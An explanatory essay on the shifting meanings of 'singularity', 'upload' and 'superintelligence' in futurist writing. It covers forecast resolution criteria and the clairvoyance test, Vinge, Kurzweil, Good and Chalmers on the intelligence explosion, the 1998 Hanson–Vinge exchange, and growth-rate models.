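# "Singularity", "robots", "uploads" and "superintelligence": what the words mean in writing about the future

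## Why the meaning of four words matters for forecasts

"Singularity", "robot", "upload" and "superintelligence" are common words in writing about the long-term future. A singularity is a point at which technological change becomes too fast or too deep for earlier expectations to hold, usually because machines have begun to design better machines. A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them. An upload is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to run in the brain's place. A superintelligence is a mind, usually a machine, that is far smarter than any human in nearly every field. These definitions are rough, and writers disagree about all four.

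The words appear in essays and books by philosophers, computer scientists and futurists, in forum posts, and in AI companies' public statements about their aims. Critics such as the rhetorician Dale Carrico say that the words have no fixed meaning and that writers use them mainly to show that they belong to a group. Defenders reply that the words name real possibilities, which people can define and test.

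The dispute matters for forecasts because a forecast assigns a probability to an event, and loose language can make either one unclear. SmartOrg's textbook *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (2021) describes an informal seminar exercise in which senior executives turned words such as "likely" into ranges of percentages. The ranges varied so much that, across a whole group, "likely" and "very likely" hardly differed. One person might mean 20 to 30 percent by "unlikely" and a colleague less than 5, without either knowing it. Forecasters can easily avoid this problem by giving a number, but an unclear event is harder to fix. Two people who both put 30 percent on "a singularity by 2050" may still be forecasting different events.

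### Vagueness, ambiguity and equivocation

A word is ambiguous when it has several distinct meanings. Liu (2025), in *Polysemy and Philosophy*, gives the usual example of "bank", which can mean the side of a river or a financial firm. The two meanings are unrelated, and context nearly always shows which one a speaker intends. Philosophers of language reserve "polysemy" for words with related senses, such as "school", which can mean a building or the people who teach there. Polysemy is more likely to cause confusion in writing about the future, because readers easily mistake related senses for one another.

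A word is vague when one meaning has no sharp boundary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, it is widely agreed that a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*, gives the example of "bald". Picasso was clearly bald and the Count of Monte Cristo clearly was not, but no rule decides the cases in between, because nobody ever fixed the number of hairs that separates bald from not bald. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people disagree with one another about borderline cases, such as whether an elevator is a vehicle, and individuals also give inconsistent answers.

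Theorists disagree about how sharply to separate ambiguity from vagueness. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats vagueness in words as a form of ambiguity, while Kennedy, in *Ambiguity and vagueness*, holds that they differ in their essential features. Kennedy's view is more useful for forecasting because the two problems have different remedies. A writer can remove ambiguity by choosing one sense of a word, but reducing vagueness requires deciding which cases that sense covers. For example, choosing the financial sense of "bank" still leaves open whether a payment app counts as one. "Singularity" is mostly ambiguous, while "superintelligence", if it means "far smarter than humans", is mostly vague.

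Ambiguity is most harmful in arguments. A reader cannot tell whether an argument is valid if a word in it may have changed meaning, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as one reason philosophers are interested in ambiguity. An argument equivocates when it uses a word in one sense in a premise and in another sense in the conclusion. Suppose someone argues that a program that imitates a dead woman's letters is an upload of her, that engineers can build such programs today, and that people can therefore survive death today by uploading. "Upload" means a convincing imitation in the premise, but in the conclusion it means a working model of the person's brain, and probably more than that.

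The same mistake is harder to notice when the words are vague. A writer can use a weak sense of "far smarter than humans" when arguing that machines will soon be that smart, and a stronger sense when describing what those machines could do.

### The clairvoyance test

An operational definition states the observation or test that determines whether a term applies. A clinic could define "bald" this way by choosing a cutoff number of hairs and a way to count them. Similarly, resolution criteria are the written rules for later judging whether a whole forecast is true or false. They cover the forecast's terms, the date, the source of evidence and the awkward cases.

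Metaculus, a website where people post probabilities for future events, depends on such rules. In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, the site asks question authors to define their terms, think through edge cases and name a fallback in case a data source stops publishing. It normally rejects any question that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve.

The clairvoyance test checks whether the rules are complete. A forecast passes if a clairvoyant, who can see every future fact, could say whether it came true without interpreting it further or asking what the forecaster meant. In SmartOrg's version, the clairvoyant has no expertise or analytical skill. Asked about a company's production costs in some future year, this clairvoyant can only look at that year's annual report, and must first ask whether the costs include depreciation and which year's dollars to use.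 The restriction matters a good deal for claims about minds, because such a clairvoyant could read out a published test score but could not judge whether a computer program is "really" a person.

Metaculus credits the test to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, but it came earlier, from decision analysis. This field developed around Stanford University in the 1960s and uses probabilities to work through hard choices. Its practitioners interviewed experts and turned their judgment into probability distributions, which works only if the quantity is defined. Carl Spetzler and Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein of the Stanford Research Institute set out the test in a paper they presented in Atlantic City in November 1972. Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted the paper in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. Howard called the test the "clarity test"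 in his 1988 paper *Decision Analysis*.

The 1972 paper took the price of wheat in a coming year as its example. A clairvoyant would need to know the quantity, the kind of wheat, the date, the exchange, and whether the price was for buying or selling. Spetzler and Staël von Holstein proposed instead the closing price of durum wheat on June 30, 1975 at the Chicago exchange. *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Stael von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) reused the example and asked for the closing price of 10,000 bushels of wheat on June 30, 1980. The 1972 wording omits the quantity and the 1978 wording omits the kind of wheat, although each text had listed the detail it left out. These omissions illustrate why SmartOrg calls the test "surprisingly difficult to pass".

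Even when people bet money on a forecast, its wording can be unclear. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about whether a restaurant would regularly sell an item made of cultured animal product for less than $100. Near the end of 2021 it was still unclear who had won, because the wording did not settle what "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to decide. Terms for future machines are even less clear than these everyday words. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* lists "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that matches humans across most cognitive tasks) among terms with too many meanings. Metaculus gives "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example of an unclear question, since it offers no way to tell one type of goal from another.

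### Rewriting "uploads will exist by 2040"

Even a clairvoyant would have to ask many questions before saying whether the forecast "uploads will exist by 2040" is correct. Does "by 2040" include the year 2040? Must the upload be of a human being, or would a worm or a mouse be enough? Must the model run, or is a scan on a disk enough? Would a chat program trained on somebody's diaries count? Does an upload "exist" if a laboratory keeps it secret? How closely must the model resemble the person, and who decides whether it does?

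A first repair might read: "A working upload of a human brain will run on a computer before January 1, 2041." That settles the date, the species and the need for a running model. The hardest question now sits inside "working". A clairvoyant without expertise could watch the computer run and still be unable to say whether the upload works. The word needs an operational definition, and the definition has to pick out one individual, because an upload in the strict sense preserves what is specific to that individual. A version that passes is much longer:

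> Before 00:00 UTC on January 1, 2041, *Nature* or *Science* will publish an article reporting that (a) researchers scanned one person's whole brain and built a computer model of it, using no information about that person except the scan; (b) the model ran for at least 24 hours of simulated time; and (c) the model correctly answered at least 70 of 100 four-option questions about private events, which the person had written and answered under seal before the scan, and it got at least 20 more right than the best scorer among three people who had each lived with the person for five years. The forecast is false if no such article appears, or if the journal retracts it before January 1, 2042.

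The clairvoyant can now look through two journals and answer yes or no. Guessing alone would give about 25 correct answers, and the three housemates show how much an outsider could know. The thresholds are arbitrary, as any precise threshold must be to some extent, and another forecaster could defend 60 or 90 instead of 70.

A more serious drawback is that the criteria can misjudge whether someone has been uploaded. The forecast would count as false if the upload were kept secret or if it faithfully modelled somebody with a poor memory, and it would count as true if nobody caught a fraud in time. The criteria also leave out whether the model is conscious and whether it is the same person who was scanned, which for many readers is the whole point of uploading.

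The same gap appears in ordinary questions. Metaculus rejects "When will the United States collapse?" as ambiguous and prefers to ask what the country's score will be in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. The replacement is clear, but a country can score low without collapsing. A contributor to the online discussion *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* cites a market on the exchange Kalshi where many traders lost real money, and concludes that it is very hard to write criteria that are unambiguous and also match the headline question. Metaculus suggests covering a broad topic with several narrow questions. For uploads, that might mean separate forecasts for a running model, the memory quiz and recognition by friends.

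Rewriting a forecast can also change its probability. Each condition added with "and" lowers the probability or leaves it unchanged. If A is "a model of a human brain runs" and B is "the model passes the quiz", then P(A and B) cannot exceed P(A). A forecaster who gave the original sentence 10 percent cannot simply use the same figure for the longer version, and may find that the 10 percent never referred to a definite event.

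### Three tests of a stable meaning

The clairvoyance test applies to sentences. A forecaster can rescue a sentence by spelling everything out, as above, while the word "upload" stays as unsettled as before. To ask whether a word has a stable technical meaning takes other tests:

1. People who use the word agree on the clear cases.
2. A stated procedure settles the borderline cases.
3. The meaning stays fixed through an argument.

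When a word is ambiguous, people tend to disagree even about the clear cases, because they are using it in different senses. When a word is only vague, they usually agree on the clear cases but have no procedure for deciding the borderline ones. Whether a word's meaning stays fixed depends on the writer as much as on the word. An author can argue soundly with a disputed term by stating one sense and keeping to it, while careless writers can equivocate even when a term is well defined.

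Failing one of these tests is not always a fault. Biologists have long worked without a single definition of "species". *A hierarchy of species concepts* counts at least 22 concepts in use, many of them incompatible. Stankowski and Ravinet (2021), in *Quantifying the use of species concepts*, surveyed researchers and found that two respondents picked at random will most likely disagree about the nature of species. Experience did not predict who disagreed with whom, but disagreement was less likely between researchers with similar training and focus who studied the same organism. Stankowski and Ravinet argue that the diversity is no problem. That is plausible as long as people who work together share a concept or say which one they are using. It is less plausible when somebody adds up species across studies that used different concepts, because the total then depends partly on the definitions.

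Astronomers had that difficulty with "planet". They had found an object, 2003 UB313, that they believed was larger than Pluto, and had to decide whether it was also a planet. In 2005, a committee of 19 planetary scientists tried to agree on a definition and failed (AAS Division for Planetary Sciences, 2006). In 2006, a second committee, of seven astronomers, journalists and historians, proposed that a planet is an object that orbits a star and is large enough for its own gravity to make it roughly spherical. Under that draft, the solar system would have had 12 planets.

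The International Astronomical Union (IAU), meeting in Prague that August, chose a narrower rule, under which a planet must orbit the Sun, be nearly round under its own gravity, and have cleared the neighborhood around its orbit (IAU 2006). This left eight planets and made Pluto a "dwarf planet". The definition passed by a large majority. The resolution that made Pluto the prototype of a new class passed 237 to 157, and a proposed name for the class failed 183 to 186.

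The vote left some vagueness. "Nearly round" has borderline cases, and the IAU promised a process for assigning them. It later conceded in *Pluto and the Developing Landscape of Our Solar System* that "everything is a continuum". But astronomers had a body with the standing to vote, they agreed on most of the measurements, and the number of planets depended on the answer.

An essayist who wonders what a superintelligence might be like can leave the word loosely defined, as biologists do with "species". A forecaster who attaches a date and a probability to it needs a more precise definition, because the forecast depends on what counts as superintelligence. Surveys of AI researchers, for example, produce different dates when the wording of the milestone changes. Astronomers had a similar problem with "planet", which the International Astronomical Union settled by voting on a definition in 2006.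 No organization has the authority to do that for "superintelligence" or "upload", so each forecaster has to write a definition.

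## The different events called "the singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly, for instance by growing without limit. Physicists use the word for places where their equations break down, such as the center of a black hole. Writers about the future borrowed the word as a metaphor and have applied it to several events, some of which could happen without the others.

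### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest use of the metaphor that later writers have found is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of the mathematician by his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in the way people live. He wrote that these gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. He does not date the conversation, say which of them chose the word, or mention intelligent machines. Just before this passage, he quotes von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science. In mathematics, a function has no limit at an essential singularity, not even infinity, but Ulam does not say whether he had this meaning in mind.

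The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge used the metaphor to make a forecast. He introduced the term in a 1983 opinion article, according to the philosopher David Chalmers in *The Singularity* (2010). Vinge gave a fuller account in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), which he presented at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research center. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He described four ways such intelligence could arise: a computer might "wake up", a large network might do so together with its users, people might become so closely linked to computers that the combination counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

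He uses the name "the Singularity" for at least four different events. The first is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which is the one he dates. The second is a runaway, in which the new minds create still smarter ones at an ever faster pace. The third is the "opaque wall across the future" that science fiction writers run into when they try to imagine what comes next. The fourth comes from his definition of the Singularity as a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". A change could fit that definition without involving intelligence.

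Vinge is inconsistent about which of these matters most. Early in the essay he writes that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and later he says that the essence is "the intellectual runaway". The first could happen without the second, since a superhuman machine might be unable to design anything better than itself. Twelve years later, in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained why he had chosen the word. In mathematics it marks a place where some regularity is lost, and in physics it marks a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know, though nothing has to become infinite in either case.

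The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a much larger audience with his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He defines the Singularity as a future period in which technological change will be so fast, and its effects so deep, that it will irreversibly transform human life. His definition requires neither superhuman machines nor a limit on prediction, although he does expect such machines. He bases his forecasts on the law of accelerating returns. According to Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity*, this law holds that each stage of an evolutionary process supplies better methods for creating the next, so progress is exponential. Any one technology, such as the shrinking of transistors, eventually reaches its limits, but another then takes over and the growth continues.

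Because Kurzweil trusts these curves, he predicts human-level AI by about 2030 and the Singularity in 2045. If machines passed human level in the early 2030s, as his timetable suggests, Vinge's Singularity would come a decade or more before Kurzweil's.

### Three schools with conflicting claims

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, sorted the meanings into three schools in a 2007 essay on the blog of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He attributed a core claim and a strong claim to each school.

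Kurzweil belongs to the school of accelerating change. Its core claim is that change speeds up because technology helps to produce more technology, and that people underestimate what is coming because they expect about as much change as they have already seen in their lives. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so a forecaster can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive.

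Yudkowsky places Vinge in the event horizon school, named after the boundary of a black hole, which nobody outside can see past. The school's core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future will be far stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because a person would have to be at least as smart as a smarter mind to know what it will do. Yudkowsky gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves a person could predict only if they could play at its level.

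The third school, in which Yudkowsky places himself and the statistician I. J. Good, expects an intelligence explosion. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. At an average of 0.9, a chain that began with one improvement would end after about ten, while at 1.1 the fiftieth round alone would contain more than a hundred. Under the strong claim, progress would run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons until it reached physical limits.

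The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Suppose a forecaster describes the computers of 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. On the strong event horizon view, the forecast is futile because nobody can predict what a smarter-than-human mind will do. On the strong explosion view, it greatly underestimates progress because machines will be doing the research. These two views also conflict with each other, because if the future after superhuman AI is absolutely unpredictable, nobody can know that it will include a rapid climb to superintelligence.

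Absolute unpredictability is the hardest of the strong claims to defend. A spectator who cannot guess Deep Blue's next move can still be confident that it will beat an amateur. People often find it easier to predict what a capable agent will achieve than how.

### Sandberg's nine meanings

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found that three schools did not cover all the published uses of the term. The table follows his list, which he restated in slightly shorter form in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)* (2011).

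| Meaning | What happens | Proponents |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | Gary Flake |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
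| Emergence of superintelligence | Someone creates a smarter-than-human intelligence | Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict | Vernor Vinge |
| Phase transition | A new form of organization appears, for example when posthumans succeed humanity | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen |
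| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings larger payoffs and more instability, until a crisis changes how the system behaves | Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West |
| Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down | Theodore Modis, the Extropian FAQ |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field becomes infinite at a finite date | Few, if any |

Some of these meanings overlap, and Sandberg notes that many writers combine several of them. Others can lead to opposite conclusions from the same evidence. If technological growth slowed down for good, someone using the inflexion sense could say that the singularity had arrived, while a follower of Kurzweil would see the slowdown as a sign that it was not coming. Yudkowsky rejects the inflexion sense because it is only a definition. He argues that a school of thought needs premises and a conclusion, and that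 nothing interesting follows from knowing when growth is fastest.

Almost no one defends the idea that progress will become infinite, but this meaning of "singularity" has done the most to discredit the term. As Sandberg complains, readers assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one and dismiss the whole subject as physically impossible.

He adds two distinctions that apply to any of the nine. A singularity can be local, if one machine or a small group pulls ahead of everybody else, or global, if the whole economy changes. It can also be fast or slow, on the time scale of computers, hardware development, human life or history. Vinge draws a similar line between a "hard takeoff", which might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning, and a "soft takeoff", which takes years and may have no clear beginning or end. Vinge counts Kurzweil's version as soft.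 Governments could respond to a global change that took thirty years, but probably not to a local one that took four days.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Of the nine meanings, the intelligence explosion has the most explicit argument behind it. Good published it in 1965. He begins with an "ultraintelligent machine", meaning one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, and his reasoning takes five steps:

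1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good thought it more likely than not that people would build such a machine in the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention they ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

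Good leaves the fourth step unstated, and Chalmers supplies the reasoning. If people designed the first machine, and it is better at design than they are, it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same holds for its successor. This shows that each machine can improve on the last, but not by how much. If the first improvement added ten points on some scale of intelligence, the second five and the third two and a half, the series could go on forever without gaining more than twenty points. Good's third step has a gap too. Large organizations design computer chips, so a machine that surpassed any single engineer might still fall short of the whole industry.

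Chalmers rebuilds the argument with three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. When he presented the argument in a talk, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained on the website of the IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, that Chalmers refused to define these terms. The paper does define them, but the definitions assume that intelligence is a single quantity that can be compared across humans, mice and machines. Chalmers acknowledges this and adopts it as a simplification. His premises are:

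1. There will be AI within centuries (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within further decades (the amplification premise).

All three hold only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers does not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial.

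Chalmers supports the equivalence premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be an AI. The philosophers J. R. Lucas and Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose each argued for a version of the main objection, that no computer can do what a brain does. Chalmers replies that the argument does not need a conventional computer. If brains depend on unusual quantum processes, as Penrose believes, engineers could build machines that use those processes too. John Searle and Ned Block object that an emulation might behave intelligently without having a mind. Chalmers replies that he measures intelligence by behavior alone, since a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. This is enough to support a claim about the machine's effects, but it doesn't show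 that the machine would have an inner life.

The extension premise depends on how people produce the first AI. Chalmers argues that they will probably use an "extendible" method, one that yields more intelligent systems as people improve it. An entry on the forum LessWrong about the *extensibility argument for greater than human intelligence* gives ordinary programming as a possible example, since all known software seems improvable. But some methods are not extendible. Chalmers points out that human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, yet nobody expects to produce geniuses by improving the process. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because a more accurate copy of a brain is not more intelligent than the original. The emulation argument therefore supports the first premise but offers little support for the second.

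The amplification premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers this thesis the most promising place to attack the argument. In a later reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, he was mildly disappointed that none concentrated on the thesis.

Diminishing returns are the main reason to doubt the thesis. Researchers tend to make the easy improvements first, so the remaining problems may become harder as fast as the researchers become smarter. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) collects several early objections, including the economist Robin Hanson's own argument from diminishing returns. He observed that computers had been making engineers more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law.

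More recently, the philosopher David Thorstad has argued the point in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper reports that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. Computers' intelligence did not grow by the same factor, and on chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential improvements in hardware gave only linear gains in performance.

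This is good evidence against assuming that intelligence grows in step with hardware, but weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion. People designed nearly all of that hardware, so the record does not include the feedback loop Good had in mind. Whether progress looks linear also depends on the scale used to measure it. In the usual chess rating system, for example, adding a fixed number of points to a player's rating multiplies their odds of winning by a fixed factor.

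Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines only become faster. Suppose that computer speed doubles after every two years of research work, and that computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year and the one after that six months. All the doublings together would take four years, after which speed would be infinite if physics allowed it. Chalmers calls this kind of divergence a "singularity" in the "very strict sense". He also describes a loose sense, in which ever faster change has unpredictable consequences, and a core sense, Good's intelligence explosion, which is the only one he uses in his argument. The loose sense combines the acceleration of Kurzweil's school with the unpredictability of Vinge's, although the two schools' strong claims contradict each other.

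### Three invented futures

Suppose that cheap energy and specialized software make the world economy double every three years from 2035 to 2065, so that it ends up about a thousand times larger, but no machine is ever smarter than an average person. This is a singularity in the sense of accelerating change, for which steady exponential growth is enough, and also in the sense of self-improving technology if the software helps to build its successors. It almost certainly meets Kurzweil's definition, since growth on that scale would transform human life, and Ulam's words would fit it too. It is not an intelligence explosion or the emergence of superintelligence. It is not much of a prediction horizon either, because a forecaster in 2045 could have extended the curve. Vinge explicitly excludes such a future, writing that without superhuman minds there would only be a glut of technical riches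 that people never properly absorbed.

In another future, a laboratory switches on a machine that outperforms every living person at every intellectual task. The machine costs a fortune to run and cannot design anything better than itself, and its owners set it to work on number theory. Twenty years later, the economy and politics look much as forecasters had expected. The singularity happened when the machine was switched on, according to the Singularity Institute's definition, but for Good, Chalmers and Kurzweil it never happened. Vinge's essay supports either answer, depending on whether superhuman intelligence or the runaway is taken as essential. This future is a counterexample to the strong event horizon claim, since a superhuman mind arrived and ordinary forecasts still came true.

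Finally, suppose a nuclear war breaks out in 2040, before anyone has built a superhuman machine, and nobody can predict who will govern, what people will eat or which technologies will survive. This war is a singularity if the word means only the point beyond which prediction fails. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) gives a broad definition, an event or phase that will radically change human civilization before mid-century, which also includes the war if taken literally. The war may also qualify as a complexity disaster, if it grew out of the instability of a closely connected world. It does not fit any of the senses that require growth or greater intelligence.

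Vinge and Chalmers treat such a war as something that would prevent a singularity, or in Chalmers's term a "defeater". Singularity Weblog's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* reprints an early remark by Vinge that an author who sets a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between "so that the world remains intelligible". Vinge was concerned with the unpredictability that comes from minds greater than human ones. A definition that mentions only unpredictability leaves out the cause and most of what he meant.

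### The 1998 exchange

Hanson found that conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea critically, so in 1998 he organized a discussion limited to Vinge's version. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Vinge answered them, and a public discussion followed from September 6 to 20 on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. *The Transhumanist Reader* later reprinted comments from the exchange (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013).

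The philosopher Nick Bostrom found three claims in Vinge's writing: that progress would become extremely fast, that superintelligence would appear, and that the future beyond would be unpredictable. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell which belonged to the definition of the singularity. If the first two came true and the third did not, it would be unclear whether there had been no singularity or whether there had been one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people did not talk past one another.

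In his replies, Vinge treated speed as only "a plausible side effect" of superintelligence. He reduced his own view to two points, much milder than the idea of an opaque wall, that people may well create superhuman intelligence if technical progress continues and that progress after that would be "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, proposed renaming the idea "the transcendence" because "singularity" has mathematical associations. Vinge agreed that the word's greatest weakness was probably its suggestion that something becomes infinite.

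Some of the disagreement was about what would happen rather than what the word meant. Hanson argued that goldfish fail to understand people because goldfish cannot think abstractly at all. People can, so he thought they could understand smarter minds at least in outline. Vinge still leaned toward the stronger view, but he said he had come to find Hanson's position more plausible over the previous five or ten years. Max More, a founder of the Extropian movement, accepted that machines would reach human level but doubted that anything sudden would follow. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity" because a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people. More and Vinge could disagree usefully because both were talking about the speed of change after superintelligence.

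On the mailing list, participants went back to discussing their own versions of the singularity. On September 11, Hanson wrote that he had asked about Vinge's concept to avoid an "elephant that becomes all things to all people". Yudkowsky replied that he was asking about "*Earth's* Singularity". He thought Vinge had noticed the Singularity, not invented it, so Vinge's opinions were irrelevant. But people can't point to a future event and argue about its nature, as they can with gold or the Moon. Yudkowsky still had to describe which event he meant, and the other participants were describing different ones.

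Five days later, Hanson wrote that he had assumed Vinge's concept was specific enough to hold people's attention, but now thought Vinge meant little more than that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". He considered Vinge's opinions about how soon and how fast the changes would come to be separate from the concept.

Bostrom eventually stopped using the word. In *Past developments and present capabilities*, the opening chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he says the book is not about the "miscellaneous notions" that people group under "the singularity". He calls Good's feedback process an "intelligence explosion".

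## The singularity as a claim about growth rates

Unlike Bostrom, some economists and AI researchers have kept the word "singularity" and tied it to a measurable quantity, such as a country's output or the efficiency of AI software. Their claims about a singularity are claims about how that quantity grows, so data can count against them.

### One equation, three kinds of growth

Much of the work that Sandberg surveys comes back to one equation for how a quantity X grows:

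X′ = g · X^φ

X might stand for knowledge, technology or output. X′ is the amount that X gains per year, g is a constant, and φ (the Greek letter phi) sets how strongly the existing stock feeds back into further growth. Dividing by X gives the growth rate, g · X^(φ−1), which behaves in one of three ways:

- If φ is below 1, the growth rate falls as X gets larger. X keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year.
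- If φ equals 1, the growth rate stays at g, and X grows exponentially.
- If φ is above 1, the growth rate rises with X, and X becomes infinite at a finite date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

Suppose that X starts at 1 and g is 0.03. X then grows at 3 percent a year at the outset, whatever φ is.

| Year | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.5 | φ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
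| 5 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.35 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| 20 | 1.69 | 1.82 | 2.04 | 2.50 |
| 30 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 3.31 | 10.00 |
| 60 | 3.61 | 6.05 | 100.00 | past the singularity |

With φ = 1, X doubles about every 23 years and never becomes infinite. With φ = 1.5, the solution is X = 1/(1 − 0.015t)², which becomes infinite after about 67 years. The growth rate in this case takes 60 years to rise from 3 percent to 30 percent, and then less than seven more to pass every finite value. With φ = 2, X becomes infinite after about 33 years.

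After five years, the largest and smallest values in the table differ by less than 2 percent, so a small measurement error would hide the difference between a curve that slows down forever and one that goes to infinity within a generation.

A slight change in the feedback can determine whether growth reaches a singularity. The roboticist Hans Moravec studied equations for growth slightly faster than exponential. If X′ = (1 + log X) · X, then X grows as a double exponential, meaning that its growth rate grows exponentially, but X is finite at every date. Squaring the logarithm is enough to produce a singularity. In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge, Kurzweil said he found it hard to justify a power above 1 on theoretical grounds, and he settled on a double exponential. He derives it by assuming that computing resources grow exponentially, independently of knowledge. Sandberg objects that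 Kurzweil's own model would reach a singularity if those resources grew along with knowledge, as they would if a richer and better-informed society built more computers.

### Why an exponential curve has no special point

The φ = 1 curve has the same shape from any starting year, and starting 23 years later only doubles its values. The "knee" where the line seems to turn upward on a chart depends on the scale and the last year shown, and it disappears on a logarithmic scale. The shape of the curve therefore can't give a date for the singularity. A forecaster who expects steady exponential growth usually gets a date by choosing a level of X that seems high enough to transform society. That is reasonable, but critics should then ask about the level rather than the curve.

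When φ is above 1, the curve does have a special point, the finite future date at which knowledge becomes infinite. The usual objection is that nothing real becomes infinite. Some growth theorists reject every case except φ = 1 for similar reasons, since a φ below 1 implies that knowledge started from nothing at a finite date in the past.

Their argument assumes that the equation holds for all time, and Sandberg sees no reason to require that of a rough model of a complicated process. He quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who write that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

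World population went through such a change. Several researchers found that its history fitted a curve of the form C/(T − t), the φ = 2 case, in which population becomes infinite in year T. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues put that date at Friday, November 13, 2026. The economist Michael Kremer later proposed that more people have more ideas and better technology feeds more people, so population growth is proportional to the square of population. The curve stopped fitting after about 1970, as growth slowed, and the predicted day passed with a little over 8 billion people alive. The equation fitted the past fairly well and correctly implied that the pattern had to break before 2026, but it could not be used to predict whether the break would be a collapse, a leap or, as happened, a gradual slowdown.

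Hanson instead models long-run economic growth as a series of exponential modes with abrupt shifts between them. In his best fit, output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting era, every 909 years in the farming era and every 6.3 years in the industrial era, although the world economy has grown more slowly than that in recent decades. A hyperbolic curve fitted the data less well. If Hanson is right, a future "singularity" could be one more shift to a faster mode, after which the growth rate would be steady again instead of rising towards infinity.

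### Economists' thresholds and tests

Economists who write about AI often avoid the question of infinity by naming a growth rate. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson (2021) defines explosive growth as a rise in gross world product of more than 30 percent a year, about ten times its recent pace. At that rate the world economy doubles in less than three years.

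It is easy to check whether an economy has passed a threshold of this kind, but the result does not determine φ. An economy that jumped to steady growth of 35 percent would pass the threshold while growing exponentially. An economy with φ = 1.1 that started at 3 percent growth would be heading for a finite-time singularity, but would take 300 years to reach 30 percent.

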